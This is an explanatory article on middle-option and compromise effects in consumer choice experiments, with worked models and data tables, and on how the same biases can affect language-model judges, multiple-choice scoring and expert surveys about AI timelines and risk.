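# Middle-option bias in language model judgments and AI risk surveys

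## What it means to favor the middle option

Middle-option bias is the tendency to pick the option that lies between the others, or to give a middling answer, because of how the options are presented. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied such effects in shoppers since the 1980s. The bias may also affect language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, when they choose products for people, answer multiple-choice tests or grade other models' work. It may also affect surveys that ask experts when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

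In a standard demonstration, Simonson and Tversky (1992, *Choice in Context*) gave students pictures and descriptions of Minolta cameras from a retail catalog. One group chose between two cameras, while another chose among the same two and a third, more expensive one.

| Camera | Price | Two-camera group (106 people) | Three-camera group (115 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
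| Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | not offered | 21% |

Leave out the people who bought the most expensive camera, and the Maxxum 3000i took 57 of the remaining 79 points, or 72 percent. Without the 7000i in the choice set (the alternatives a respondent sees at one time), it had taken 50 percent. This gain of 22 points is a compromise effect: an option gains support relative to a rival when an added alternative makes it the intermediate one. Write M for the middle option, L for the lower one, and P₂ and P₃ for an option's share in the two-option and three-option sets. Then:

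compromise effect = P₃(M) / (P₃(M) + P₃(L)) − P₂(M)

For the cameras this is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.22) − 0.50 = 0.22, with a standard error of about 0.07. A result of zero would mean the new camera drew buyers from the other two in proportion to their original shares. The subtraction matters because a large share for the middle option may only mean that it is the best option.

Simonson and Tversky ran the study again to check whether people had learned something about the camera market from seeing the 7000i. This time everyone looked over five cameras, including these three, before choosing from the set of two or the set of three, and the effect appeared again.

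### Two rules of consistent choice

If people have stable preferences before they shop, their choices should obey certain rules. One is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that adding a third option should not change how people divide between the first two. The camera buyers' choices violated this rule. Buyers split evenly between the two cheaper models when those were the only options, so after the 7000i took 21 percent, each of the others should have kept 39.5 percent. Instead, the cheapest model got 22 percent and the middle one got 57 percent.

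Researchers use the name IIA for several different conditions. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, use it for a condition on how strongly people prefer one option to another across a series of pairs. The version that matters here concerns the ratio between two options' shares. Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, call this version the constant ratio rule to avoid confusion.

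Regularity is a weaker condition than IIA. It requires only that adding an option never raise another option's share. The Maxxum 3000i's share rose from 50 to 57 percent, but with groups of this size the standard error of that difference is almost seven points, so the rise could easily be chance. Simonson and Tversky tested only the relative share, and they point out that a compromise effect need not violate regularity. The experiment is therefore good evidence against IIA but very weak evidence against regularity. Only a rise in raw share contradicts regularity. Davis-Stober and colleagues call such a rise the strong compromise effect, and a rise in relative share the weak one.

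The shares also come from two groups of people, and pooled shares can shift even if nobody's preferences do. Davis-Stober and colleagues construct an example, adapted here to cameras. Half the population likes the middle camera best. A quarter ranks the cheapest first, then the most expensive, then the middle one. The last quarter ranks the most expensive first, then the cheapest, then the middle one. This population splits evenly when offered only the two cheaper cameras. When offered all three, half take the middle camera and a quarter take each of the others. Among people who choose one of the two cheaper cameras, the middle camera's share therefore rises from 50 to 67 percent.

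The example depends on the last quarter of customers having odd preferences, though. They like the most expensive camera best but prefer the cheapest to the middle one. Simonson and Tversky argue that under plausible assumptions about how people rank such options, a new top-end model should take more business from the middle model than from the cheapest. In their data, the cheapest camera lost 28 percentage points and the middle one lost none. Davis-Stober and colleagues note that the plausibility of those assumptions is partly a matter of judgment. This problem is easier to handle with language models, because a researcher can give the same model both choice sets as often as needed.

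The usual evidence against regularity comes from the attraction effect, in which an option gains support when someone adds a clearly worse version of it to the choice set. Simonson and Tversky offered people six dollars or an elegant Cross pen, and 36 percent chose the pen. When they added a second, unattractive pen, 2 percent chose it and the Cross pen's share rose to 46 percent. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) treats the effect as a violation of regularity, a minimum condition of most models of choice, and *Context-Dependent Preferences* (Tversky and Simonson, 1993) includes rising shares among the findings that standard theory cannot accommodate. The pen result is weak, reaching only the 10 percent significance level, and later researchers using realistic products could not reproduce several attraction experiments, including two from *Choice in Context*.

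The attraction and compromise effects are easy to confuse because in both, adding a third option makes one of the original two more popular. They differ in the kind of option added. In the attraction example, the ugly pen is worse than the Cross pen and has no advantages. In the compromise example, the Maxxum 7000i is a better camera at a higher price, and a fifth of the buyers chose it. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) makes the same distinction when it tests whether language models built to imitate particular people can predict those people's choices.

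### Four meanings of "the middle"

The Maxxum 3000i's price and features fall between those of its two rivals, regardless of the order in which the catalog lists the three. The compromise effect concerns this kind of middle option. Simonson and Tversky attribute it to extremeness aversion, the tendency to avoid options whose attributes are at the ends of the range.

An option can also be in the middle of a list. If a model recommends the second of three résumés, then recommends whichever one is second after someone shuffles them, the applicants' qualifications can't explain its choices. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) tested language models on résumés and colors and found that they favored the middle position when comparing three options, a pattern it named centrality bias. This is a form of position bias, a preference for an option because of where it appears. According to *On the Position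 Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), position bias is pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) and almost absent in models that reason at length before they answer.

A rating scale has a midpoint even when there is only one item to rate, so a grader can give an essay a middle score, such as 3 out of 5, without seeing any other essay. A grader who does this for strong and weak essays alike shows central tendency bias, the habit of scoring near the middle of a scale and avoiding its ends.

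Another kind of middle option is the middle item in a survey's list of scenarios or probability ranges. A question might describe slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and ask which is most likely. Another might ask for the risk of a catastrophe and offer "below 1 percent", "1 to 10 percent" and "above 10 percent". Whoever writes the question decides what the middle option covers. If the cutoffs were 10 and 50 percent instead, an expert who chose the middle option would be reporting a much higher risk.

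In practice, the option with the middle value is often also in the middle position, which is how studies come to confuse the two. A shop that lists its cameras by price puts the mid-priced one in the middle of the page, and a survey that lists probability ranges from low to high puts the central range in the middle of the list. If a model picks the second of three options sorted by price, the experimenter can't yet tell whether the price or the position led to that choice.

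### How models and experts give their answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When a prompt lists options A to D and ends with "Answer:", each letter gets some of that probability, and a researcher can read the model's choice from those numbers. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a competition on Arabic and Islamic culture, scored its multiple-choice questions this way. A program calculated how likely the model was to continue with each label, converted the results into probabilities that add up to one, and chose the most likely label. It scored only the label, not the option's text, so that long answers were at no disadvantage.

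The other method is to let the model write its answer. The result then depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token. At temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and higher settings make the draw more even. Suppose a model puts 36 percent on the middle option and 34 and 30 percent on its neighbors. It picks the middle option in a little over a third of its answers at temperature 1 and in all of them at temperature 0, so a slight lean can look like a firm preference. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, notes that the letter the model writes can differ from the most probable letter only when the temperature is above 0.

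The compromise-effect formula uses choice shares, but asking a model one question at temperature 0 can only give a share of 0 or 100 percent. To get usable shares, the experimenter has to average over many questions, draw repeated answers at a higher temperature, or work from the underlying probabilities. People's choices are also somewhat random, which is why the rules of choice above are stated in terms of shares. In studies that Rieskamp and colleagues review, participants who saw the same pair of gambles twice changed their choice in roughly a quarter of cases.

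Probabilities are not always available. *MORABLES* could not obtain them for several commercial models or for the reasoning models it tested. Probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before it answers, because its first token is then usually an ordinary word such as "The" or "Let". In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small open models to reason through multiple-choice science questions and scored only the first character of each response. Average accuracy was 14 percent, against 80 percent with prompts that did not ask for reasoning. Searching the same responses for the final answer recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

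A large language model (LLM) judge is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), the judge is prompted to act as an expert evaluator and decide whether a response is correct, given the question and the expected answer. A yes-or-no verdict like this has no middle option. Other judges work without a reference answer and give a mark out of 5 or 10, or choose among several responses, so the scale and the order of the responses can affect their judgments. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models checking a response against a reference answer agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, while models judging without one agreed with them poorly.

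Elicitation is the procedure for drawing out a belief or preference as an answer. It includes the question's wording, the options and the response format. An expert elicitation puts questions to specialists, usually because no experiment or record can answer them. For example, surveyors might ask a panel of AI researchers for the probability of some event by 2050 and report the median. They can let respondents write in a number or choose from a row of ranges, and they can put the question before or after a paragraph of background.

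That background paragraph may itself influence answers through anchoring, the pull of an estimate toward a number or description the respondent saw beforehand. If the background mentions a forecast of 10 percent, answers may drift toward 10. Anchoring can occur without a menu of options, and an extreme anchor pulls answers toward the extreme, so anchoring can either produce a middle answer or prevent one. Simonson and Tversky remark that anchoring, like the effects of a choice set, often operates without people noticing.

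### Three explanations of a middle answer

People without a settled view may form a preference by comparing the options they are given. An intermediate option does well in that comparison because its disadvantages are small, and people weigh disadvantages more heavily than advantages (an extension of loss aversion). People may also infer something from the range of options. A buyer who knows only that their tastes are about average can treat the range as a guide to what other people want, and sensibly choose the middle. Or respondents may be reacting to an option's position on the page or scale, with little regard to what the option is.

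Choice shares alone do not always show which of these accounts is true. *Extending Compromise Models*, a marketing paper, favors the view that people construct their preferences as they choose, but it acknowledges that its statistical models capture the compromise effect whichever of the first two accounts is true.

When most experts in a survey choose the middle range for the risk of an AI catastrophe, how to interpret the result depends on why they chose it. If the ranges created their opinion, the experts had no earlier estimate for a better questionnaire to uncover, and different ranges would have produced a different opinion. If they read the ranges as a hint about what informed people consider plausible, they behaved reasonably, but the result partly reflects the survey designers' own assumptions. If they were drawn to the center of the page, they may well hold a real estimate that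 asking them to write in a number would have revealed.

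## The view that the set of options creates the preference

People often know what they like without knowing how much of one good thing they would give up for another. A shopper may want a cheap, good camera but not know how much an extra feature is worth to them. On this view, such people settle the trade-off only when they have to choose, and they use the available options to do it.

Simonson and Tversky tested the idea with gifts that combined cash and coupons, each coupon good for a book or a compact disc. Students first made three choices in which each extra coupon meant giving up either $5 or $15 in cash. Everyone then chose between the same gifts, at $10 per coupon, knowing that one student would really receive a gift they had picked. Of the students who had seen $5 coupons, 73 percent took the gift with more cash, compared with 47 percent of those who had seen $15 coupons. A similar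 experiment with computer memory found a larger shift, but people could have learned from the earlier prices what memory normally costs. In the gift experiment, the earlier prices gave students no information about how much they wanted a book, so a student who already knew that a book was worth $12 to them had no reason to change their mind.

### Choosing the option with the best reasons

Simonson had earlier proposed that people who cannot decide on the merits pick the option with the best reasons behind it. An option can be defended as a compromise only when there are other options on either side of it. Simonson predicted the compromise effect from this idea and then tested for it. One hint came from an earlier attraction experiment, whose participants said afterward that the favored item felt like the safe choice.

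In the main experiment, 372 students chose among products described by two numbers. One calculator had 16 functions and a 3 percent chance of needing repair within two years. When it was the most basic of three calculators, 26 percent chose it. When it was between a simpler, more reliable model and one with more functions, 48 percent did. Across 11 such comparisons, being in the middle raised an option's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points, and nine of the increases were statistically significant.

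A weakness of these comparisons is that an option's share also depends on which other options are available. A test with calculator batteries avoids this problem. Everyone chose between a 12-hour battery with a 2 percent risk of corrosion and a 14-hour battery with a 4 percent risk, but some questionnaires also described a third battery that was not available. When the unavailable battery lasted 10 hours and never corroded, 66 percent chose the 12-hour battery. When it lasted 16 hours and had a 6 percent risk, 40 percent did. Because everyone chose between the same two batteries, a mix of customers with unusual but fixed rankings cannot explain the shift. The questionnaire also told everyone the full range of values on the market, so the description of the third battery gave them little new information.

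If people choose based on reasons, those who expect to defend their choice should choose the middle option more often. In a pilot study with 147 students, they did. In the main experiment, Simonson told half the students that a booklet would list their choices by name for the class to evaluate, and promised the other half confidentiality. Expecting evaluation made the attraction effect significantly stronger but added only 2.6 points to the compromise effect, an increase that could easily be chance. Simonson offers a reasonable explanation, though it relies on a subgroup. Students at two of the three universities barely registered the prospect of evaluation, and the predicted difference does appear at the third.

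Another 100 students predicted how a class would react to each choice. They expected less criticism of a middle option but did not think it would be easier to justify. Sixty-five said they would be more likely to criticize a person who tends to avoid middle options, and 35 said a person who tends to choose them, whom some described as "wishy washy". So the middle option seems better for avoiding blame than for making an argument.

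Simonson also asked 21 graduate students to think aloud as they chose. Of the transcripts that ended in the compromise, 71 percent were longer than the median, against 32 percent of the others. Most of those who took the middle option gave its position as their reason. The sample is small, and people's stated reasons are not always the real ones, but the long transcripts count against the idea that the middle is a shortcut for people who don't want to think. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) later extended the account to other kinds of decision. It argued that people look for reasons that satisfy themselves as well as others, which would explain why the compromise effect also appeared among students who had been promised confidentiality.

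### Why the extremes lose

Extremeness aversion is a more mechanical explanation. Simonson and Tversky extend loss aversion to comparisons between options, treating an option's disadvantages relative to a rival as losses and its advantages as gains.

Suppose three products have scores for quality and cheapness: L (0, 2), M (1, 1) and H (2, 0). Losses count double. Compared with M, L is one point worse on quality (−2) and one point better on cheapness (+1), for a total of −1. M also scores −1 compared with L, so the two tie when they are the only options. When H is added, each option is compared with the two others.

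| Option | Against L | Against M | Against H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L (0, 2) | – | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| M (1, 1) | −1 | – | −1 | −2 |
| H (2, 0) | −2 | −1 | – | −3 |

M has the highest value only because H is in the set. Adding H lowers the value of L more than that of M, since L is further from H. If losses count λ times as much as gains, M's lead is λ − 1, so there is no lead when losses and gains count equally (λ = 1).

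The middle option can also gain against only one neighbor, a pattern called polarization, which Chernev (2004) describes in *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice*. The same arithmetic can produce it. If losses of quality count double and losses of cheapness count once, M beats L by one point in a pair and by two in the full set, so adding H helps M against L. But H beats M by one point whether or not L is present. A shop with customers like these could move them up from the cheapest model by adding an expensive one, but adding a cheap model would not move them down from the expensive one.

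Whether an option seems extreme depends on the other options in the set. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies, with 9,671 participants, in which people given more options chose objectively more extreme ones. Larger sets tend to have several options near each end, so a very expensive product may not stand out as the extreme one.

Extremeness aversion also affects numerical estimates. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, ran seven studies in which 5,279 people adjusted an estimate up or down from a starting number. Participants were less likely to adjust beyond a given amount when that amount was closer to the largest adjustment allowed, even though the limit was plainly irrelevant to the answer. A survey that asks for a number can therefore produce this aversion even if it offers no products or scenarios to choose from.

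### A formal model of the middle option's advantage

Marketing researchers have built this dependence on the set into statistical models of choice. One of them, from work by Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan in 2004, is the contextual concavity model. It measures each option from the worst value in the set and assumes that each further improvement matters less than the one before:

value of an option = (a₁ − min₁)^c + (a₂ − min₂)^c

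Here a₁ and a₂ are the values the buyer places on the option's two attributes, min₁ and min₂ are the lowest such values for each attribute among the available options, and c is a number between 0 and 1.

This example uses the same three products, with c set to ½. When only L and M are available, the lowest quality is 0 and the lowest cheapness is 1, so L is worth √0 + √1 = 1 and M is worth √1 + √0 = 1. Adding H lowers the minimum cheapness to 0. M is now worth √1 + √1 = 2, while L and H are each worth √2, or about 1.41, because the square root favors two modest advantages over one large one.

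The usual rule for turning values into choice shares makes each share proportional to e raised to the option's value. With H present, M takes 47 percent of all choices and 64 percent of the choices that go to either M or L, compared with 50 percent when H is absent. This is a compromise effect of 14 points, even though M's share of all choices falls from 50 to 47 percent. If c is 1, the three options tie and the effect disappears.

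*Extending Compromise Effect Models to Complex Buying Situations and Other Context Effects* (Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan, 2004) reports that models in which an option's value depends on its rivals predicted choices better than the standard model, even when the standard model was corrected for possible errors in measuring people's tastes. However, explanations based on loss aversion and on diminishing returns turned out to be equivalent in theory and in the data, so while a good fit shows that the set matters, it can't show that people feel missing features as losses.

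### A compromise that is not in the middle

Under both calculations, the option between the others has the advantage, but Chernev found a case where people don't favor it. For example, products might be rated out of 100 on two attributes, with a choice between (60, 60), (70, 50) and (80, 40). The middle option is (70, 50), but (60, 60) looks more moderate because its two ratings are equal. Chernev tested sets like this with 360 students, using phones rated in points, wines rated in stars and sunscreens rated with partly filled circles.

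| Where the balanced option was | First option | Middle option | Last option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 22.9% | 16.7% | **60.4%** |
| Middle | 20.6% | **58.7%** | 20.6% |
| First | **57.1%** | 26.2% | 16.7% |
| Absent, first set | 20.8% | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Absent, second set | 34.0% | 45.1% | 20.8% |

The balanced option (in bold) had a share of 57 to 60 percent in every position. When it was at one end, the middle option's share averaged 21 percent, compared with 44 percent in the sets without one. The two sets without a balanced option still show a compromise effect, because they have two options in common and each option's share was about ten points higher in the set where it was in the middle.

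Chernev argues that when attributes share a scale, people compare an option's ratings with each other and use equal ratings as the reference point for judging what is extreme. But someone with stable tastes might also prefer the balanced option, if going from 50 to 60 on one attribute is worth more to them than going from 60 to 70 on the other. The balanced option's popularity is therefore weak evidence that the set of options created the preference, and better evidence that researchers can misidentify the compromise when every attribute has the same scale.

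### How large and reliable the effect is

*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016) gives the broadest estimate, combining 142 experimental observations. People chose middle options significantly more often than others. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the experiment's design, varying by up to three times the average. The effect tended to be weaker for trade-offs between price and quality, for goods people use up quickly, and in comparisons of a two-option set with a three-option set. It was stronger when products differed on more attributes or when the added option was of high quality.

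Studies also measure the effect in different ways. Some record the change in an option's raw share, others the change in its share relative to a rival, and others only how often people pick the middle of three options. Neumann and colleagues found that these measures can give very different effect sizes and even opposite conclusions about what strengthens the effect. Counting middle choices is the least informative method because it involves no comparison group.

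The compromise effect does not always appear when real money is at stake. In *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2021) had pairs of players negotiate over contracts that paid each player a set amount, or nothing if they failed to agree. Adding a third contract that turned an existing one into a compromise made agreement on that contract more likely, but only for some payoffs. This happened when the two original contracts were mirror images, each favoring a different player, and the players didn't disagree too sharply about which to take. The addition could have little effect when a contract already paid both players equally and well. Players knew the amounts, so they had no hidden quality to infer from the set of options. But two people who need to agree may settle on a compromise because each expects the other to accept it, regardless of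 what they would choose alone.

*Fast then Slow*, by Crosetto and Gaudeul, found a significant effect in the opposite direction, with the middle option losing support. One reversal does not overturn the meta-analysis's general finding, but it makes it risky to assume that a new group of respondents will favor the middle.

### Numbers, pictures and real products

Many of these experiments ask people to choose between rows of numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, object that people rarely shop this way. Someone buying a television looks at the screens in the store rather than comparing a picture quality of 7.3 for $390 with 8.8 for $610. The researchers knew of only five studies that had found an attraction effect with less artificial options. In their own experiments, the effect shrank or disappeared when pictures or direct experience replaced the numbers.

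Huber, Payne and Puto, who discovered the attraction effect, and Simonson both published replies. They argued that the effect occurs only if people notice that one option is clearly worse than another, so a failed replication means little if the participants never noticed. Simonson had similarly predicted in 1989 that more realistic tasks would hide the relationships between options and add noise to the choices. If shoppers often miss the inferior option, however, the attraction effect may be real and still have little influence on what they buy.

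There is some evidence on the other side. Simonson and Tversky showed students catalog pictures and descriptions of five microwave ovens before asking them to choose. A Panasonic oven's share rose from 43 to 60 percent when the options also included a second Panasonic with a much smaller discount. With 60 people per group, the result was barely statistically significant. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides firmer support. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect their data, so they can't quietly drop a failed experiment. The attraction effect appeared in every condition, though its strength depended on the order of the options and whether participants saw numbers or graphics.

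The objection applies less well to the compromise effect. Neumann and colleagues found that extremeness aversion was stronger when attributes were not numeric, the opposite of what Frederick and colleagues' results would suggest. But a non-numeric attribute may be only a verbal description, which is very different from tasting a drink or looking at a screen. The compromise effect is also less demanding, because people need to see which option is in between but don't have to spot one that is worse in every way.

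### Whether thinking produces the effect

In *Contextual Deliberation and Preference Construction*, Guo (2016) argues that choosing the middle option can be rational. People who can't yet rank their options may think before they choose, by recalling past experience or looking for more information. The available options affect how much thinking is worthwhile, so adding one can change how much people deliberate and therefore what they choose.

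In *Testing the Role of Contextual Deliberation in the Compromise Effect*, Guo (2022) tested this in five experiments with more than 1,000 people. The compromise effect was larger when people took longer to respond, and response time statistically accounted for about half of it. Response time is an imperfect measure of deliberation, since people may also respond slowly because a choice is hard. But the experiments also manipulated deliberation directly, by limiting time, asking people to articulate their preferences or changing the order of tasks. These changes altered the size of the effect, as the theory predicts.

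These results are consistent with Simonson's long transcripts. In Simonson's account, people deliberate, fail to find a clear favorite and use the compromise to break the tie, whereas Guo thinks deliberation partly reveals what they would like best. We can't tell from response times alone which interpretation is right. If Guo's is, a middle choice can reflect a preference that the person already had but was only dimly aware of, and a question that makes people think harder could increase middle answers without making them less accurate.

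More time can weaken some context effects. In *Fast then Slow*, participants initially favored the option that had a similar but clearly inferior alternative, but this attraction effect shrank or disappeared as they revised their choices over the following seconds. It persisted only when they were nearly indifferent between the options. Giving people longer to answer may therefore remove an attraction effect while preserving or even enlarging a compromise effect.

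Simonson has since moved away from the idea that people build each preference from scratch. In a review of published and unpublished research, described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Consumers Habitually Seek the Middle Ground*, Simonson, Aner Sela and Sanjay Sood suggest that avoiding extremes is an ingrained habit. If so, people bring the habit to each choice, and the set determines only which option it leads them to pick. A habit should need little deliberation, so it fits poorly with the half of the effect that Guo traces to response time, but it could help explain the other half.

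## The view that the set of options carries information

The rule that an added option should not change how people divide between the first two assumes that they learn nothing from the addition, which is often false in a shop. Retailers choose what to stock partly based on what sells, so a customer who knows little about a product can learn about other people's needs by looking at the shelf.

*A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect* (Wernerfelt, 1995) uses this idea to explain the compromise effect without assuming that anyone is irrational. Consumers often can't say how much of an attribute they want, but they have a fair idea of how their tastes compare with other people's. Someone buying a first suitcase may not know whether they need 40 liters or 60, but may know that they pack about as much as most people. If a shop sells suitcases of 40, 60 and 80 liters, presumably to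 suit light, average and heavy packers, the 60-liter one is this customer's best guess.

Suppose a quarter of travelers pack light, half are average and a quarter pack heavily, and none of them can judge liters. If a shop sells only 40- and 60-liter suitcases, light packers take the smaller one and heavy packers take the larger one. Average travelers can't tell which suits them, so they split evenly, and each suitcase gets 50 percent of customers. If the shop adds an 80-liter suitcase, light packers take the smallest, average travelers take the middle one and heavy packers take the largest. Among customers who choose one of the original two, 67 percent now take the 60-liter suitcase, a compromise effect of 17 points.

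The effect depends on the travelers' ignorance. If they all knew that 40, 60 and 80 liters were the right sizes for the three groups, average and heavy packers would both have bought the 60-liter suitcase in the first shop, giving it 75 percent. Adding the largest suitcase would then have lowered the 60-liter suitcase's relative share to 67 percent.

An average traveler who follows this rule would buy the 80-liter suitcase from a shop that sold 60-, 80- and 100-liter sizes. This is a reasonable guess if the shop serves ordinary customers, even though it looks inconsistent, but it would be a mistake in a shop for mountaineers.

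Sellers can take advantage of such guesses. Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, analyzed markets in which buyers draw conclusions from a firm's product line and the firm takes this into account. The compromise effect can arise in these markets even though every buyer is rational. A firm may introduce a "premium loss leader", an expensive product of needlessly high quality that raises demand for its other products. Real buyers who don't allow for this tactic will overestimate how much quality other people want.

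Buyers may also learn from how closely the products are spaced. In three controlled experiments and one natural experiment, Bertini and Wathieu found that people would pay more for high-quality products and less for low-quality ones when the range was crowded. Their explanation is that buyers infer from a crowded range that other customers care about small differences in quality. This inference pushes people away from the middle, so this view does not always predict a middle choice.

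### How much of the effect inference explains

Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, tried to measure how much inference contributes to context effects. They ran a standard context-effect experiment and also asked participants where they thought the available products lay on a line from low price and quality to high. From those answers they calculated that inference alone would produce a context effect two-thirds as large as the average effect they observed. Inference also accounted for about half of the variation in the effect between product categories.

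This is the best evidence that the information view matters for consumer choice, but it comes from one set of products. The calculation also assumes that people's beliefs about the products led to their choices. Some participants may have been drawn to a product first and then described the market in a way that fit that preference.

A buyer who is unsure of their own tastes might also choose a moderate product as a hedge. If they don't know whether they will care more about a laptop's weight or its speed, a laptop that is decent on both limits their regret. *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) shows that some statistical models of the compromise effect can be derived from rational choice under this kind of uncertainty. The good fit of these models is therefore not evidence of irrationality. Simple hedging doesn't fully explain the effect, though, because it would favor the moderate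 laptop just as much before the shop added a third one.

### What people learn from a questionnaire

Respondents can make similar inferences about a survey, since they usually assume the researcher knew something about the subject when writing the answer options. In *Response scales*, Schwarz, Hippler, Deutsch and colleagues (1985) asked 132 adults how much television they watched each day. One group answered on a scale of mostly low amounts and the other on one of mostly high amounts.

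| Low scale | Share | High scale | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ½ hour | 7.4% | Up to 2½ hours | 62.5% |
| ½ to 1 hour | 17.7% | 2½ to 3 hours | 23.4% |
| 1 to 1½ hours | 26.5% | 3 to 3½ hours | 7.8% |
| 1½ to 2 hours | 14.7% | 3½ to 4 hours | 4.7% |
| 2 to 2½ hours | 17.7% | 4 to 4½ hours | 1.6% |
| More than 2½ hours | 16.2% | More than 4½ hours | 0.0% |

In the low-scale group, 16.2 percent reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5 percent of the high-scale group (the sum of its top five categories). Everyone could answer truthfully on either scale, so a lack of suitable options can't explain the difference.

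In *Response alternatives*, Schwarz and Hippler (1990) explain the result by comparing a survey to a conversation. People in conversation expect each other to say only what is relevant and informative, and respondents expect the same of the answer categories. They take the middle of the scale to be the typical amount and the ends to be unusual amounts. Most people don't remember each evening of television separately, so they estimate, using the scale as a starting point. Someone who thinks of themselves as an average viewer can choose the middle.

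But most of the high-scale group chose the lowest category on their scale, and only one in eight chose either of the two middle ones. People seem to have combined the scale with what they already knew about their habits.

Other answers in the same research support the idea that people learned from the scale. Low-scale respondents estimated that the average person watched less television. They also rated television as more important in their own lives, even though they reported watching less of it. If the scale had only lowered their estimate of their own viewing, they should have rated television as less important. The ratings make sense if they compared themselves with an average viewer whose habits they inferred from the scale. In a second experiment, with 79 employees, low-scale respondents were also less satisfied with the variety of their leisure activities.

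Expertise does not always prevent this. Schwarz and Hippler describe a study in which experienced physicians judged a symptom that occurred "twice a week". The physicians were more likely to consider it serious when the patient had reported it on a low-frequency scale, where twice a week looked like a lot.

People also use the scale to interpret the question. Respondents who used a low-frequency scale to report how often they felt "really annoyed" later gave more extreme examples of annoyance, apparently because they took the question to be about rare events. The numbers printed beside the answers can also affect which answer people choose. When Germans rated their success in life from 0 to 10, 34 percent chose a value from 0 to 5. When the same 11 points ran from −5 to +5, only 13 percent chose a value from −5 to 0. Respondents took "not at all successful" to mean an absence of success when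 it was next to a 0, and failure when it was next to a −5.

The television result replicated consistently in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), a project that repeated 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Toepoel, Vis and colleagues (2006), in *Design of Web Questionnaires*, found an even larger difference in a representative Dutch panel. They randomly assigned 2,393 people to a low scale, a high scale or an open question. On the low scale, 22.0 percent reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 53.6 percent on the high scale and 52.1 percent on the open question. If the open answers are the most accurate, the high scale distorted the results little, while the low scale understated the share of heavy viewers by about 30 percentage points. For birthday parties attended in a year, the open answers fell between those from the two scales.

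The effect is weaker when people have better information. Toepoel and colleagues found that scales changed answers about television more than answers about holidays, which people can recall individually. According to Schwarz and Hippler, the effect disappears when respondents can refresh their memory with a program guide. Nobody can look up the probability of an AI catastrophe, so respondents asked to estimate it may rely heavily on the ranges they see.

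Toepoel and colleagues also found the largest television effect among people who scored low on both enjoying thinking and forming opinions. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the information view. Using a scale as a hint may be sensible, but these respondents may have done so because it was easiest. Toepoel and colleagues describe the result as anchoring, which doesn't require respondents to believe anything about what the researcher knows.

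### Equal shares for the listed categories

Surveys often ask for a probability for each of several categories instead of a single choice. A respondent who knows nothing about the subject might start by giving every category the same probability, assuming that the survey's author would not list a category that hardly mattered. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people start from an equal split and then move too little toward what they believe. The probabilities they give therefore depend on the number and boundaries of the categories, an effect called partition dependence.

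*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) models such answers as a weighted combination of the person's own belief and an equal split. A simple version is:

reported probability = a/n + (1 − a) × own belief

Here n is the number of categories and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the equal split. Someone with a = 0 reports exactly what they believe, and someone with a = 1 gives every category the same probability.

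Suppose an expert believes a technology has a 70 percent chance of arriving before 2040, a 25 percent chance of arriving from 2040 to 2059, and a 5 percent chance of arriving later or never. If a is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the equal split across three categories contributes 0.5/3, or about 17 points, to each answer. The expert's belief adds 0.5 × 70 = 35 points to the first answer, bringing it to about 52 percent.

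Now suppose the survey divides the first category into "before 2030" and "2030 to 2039". The equal split then contributes 12.5 points to each of the four categories. The two early categories together receive 25 points from it, plus 35 points from half of the expert's 70 percent, for a total of 60.

| Arrival | Own belief | Report with three categories | Report with early category split |
|---|---|---|---|
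| Before 2040 | 70% | 52% | 60% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 25% | 29% | 25% |
| 2060 or later, or never | 5% | 19% | 15% |

The expert's opinion is the same in both surveys. The two early categories total 60 percent however the expert divides the 70 percent between them. If the survey had split the last category instead, the combined probability of its two parts would have risen from 19 to 27.5 percent, more than five times the probability the expert gives it.

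Partition dependence can look like a preference for the middle even if nobody has one. If the three categories are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the expert's beliefs average 1.35, but the reported probabilities average about 1.68, halfway between 1.35 and 2, the middle category. The middle category gains only four percentage points. Most of the shift comes from the expert giving too little probability to the most likely category and too much to the least likely one.

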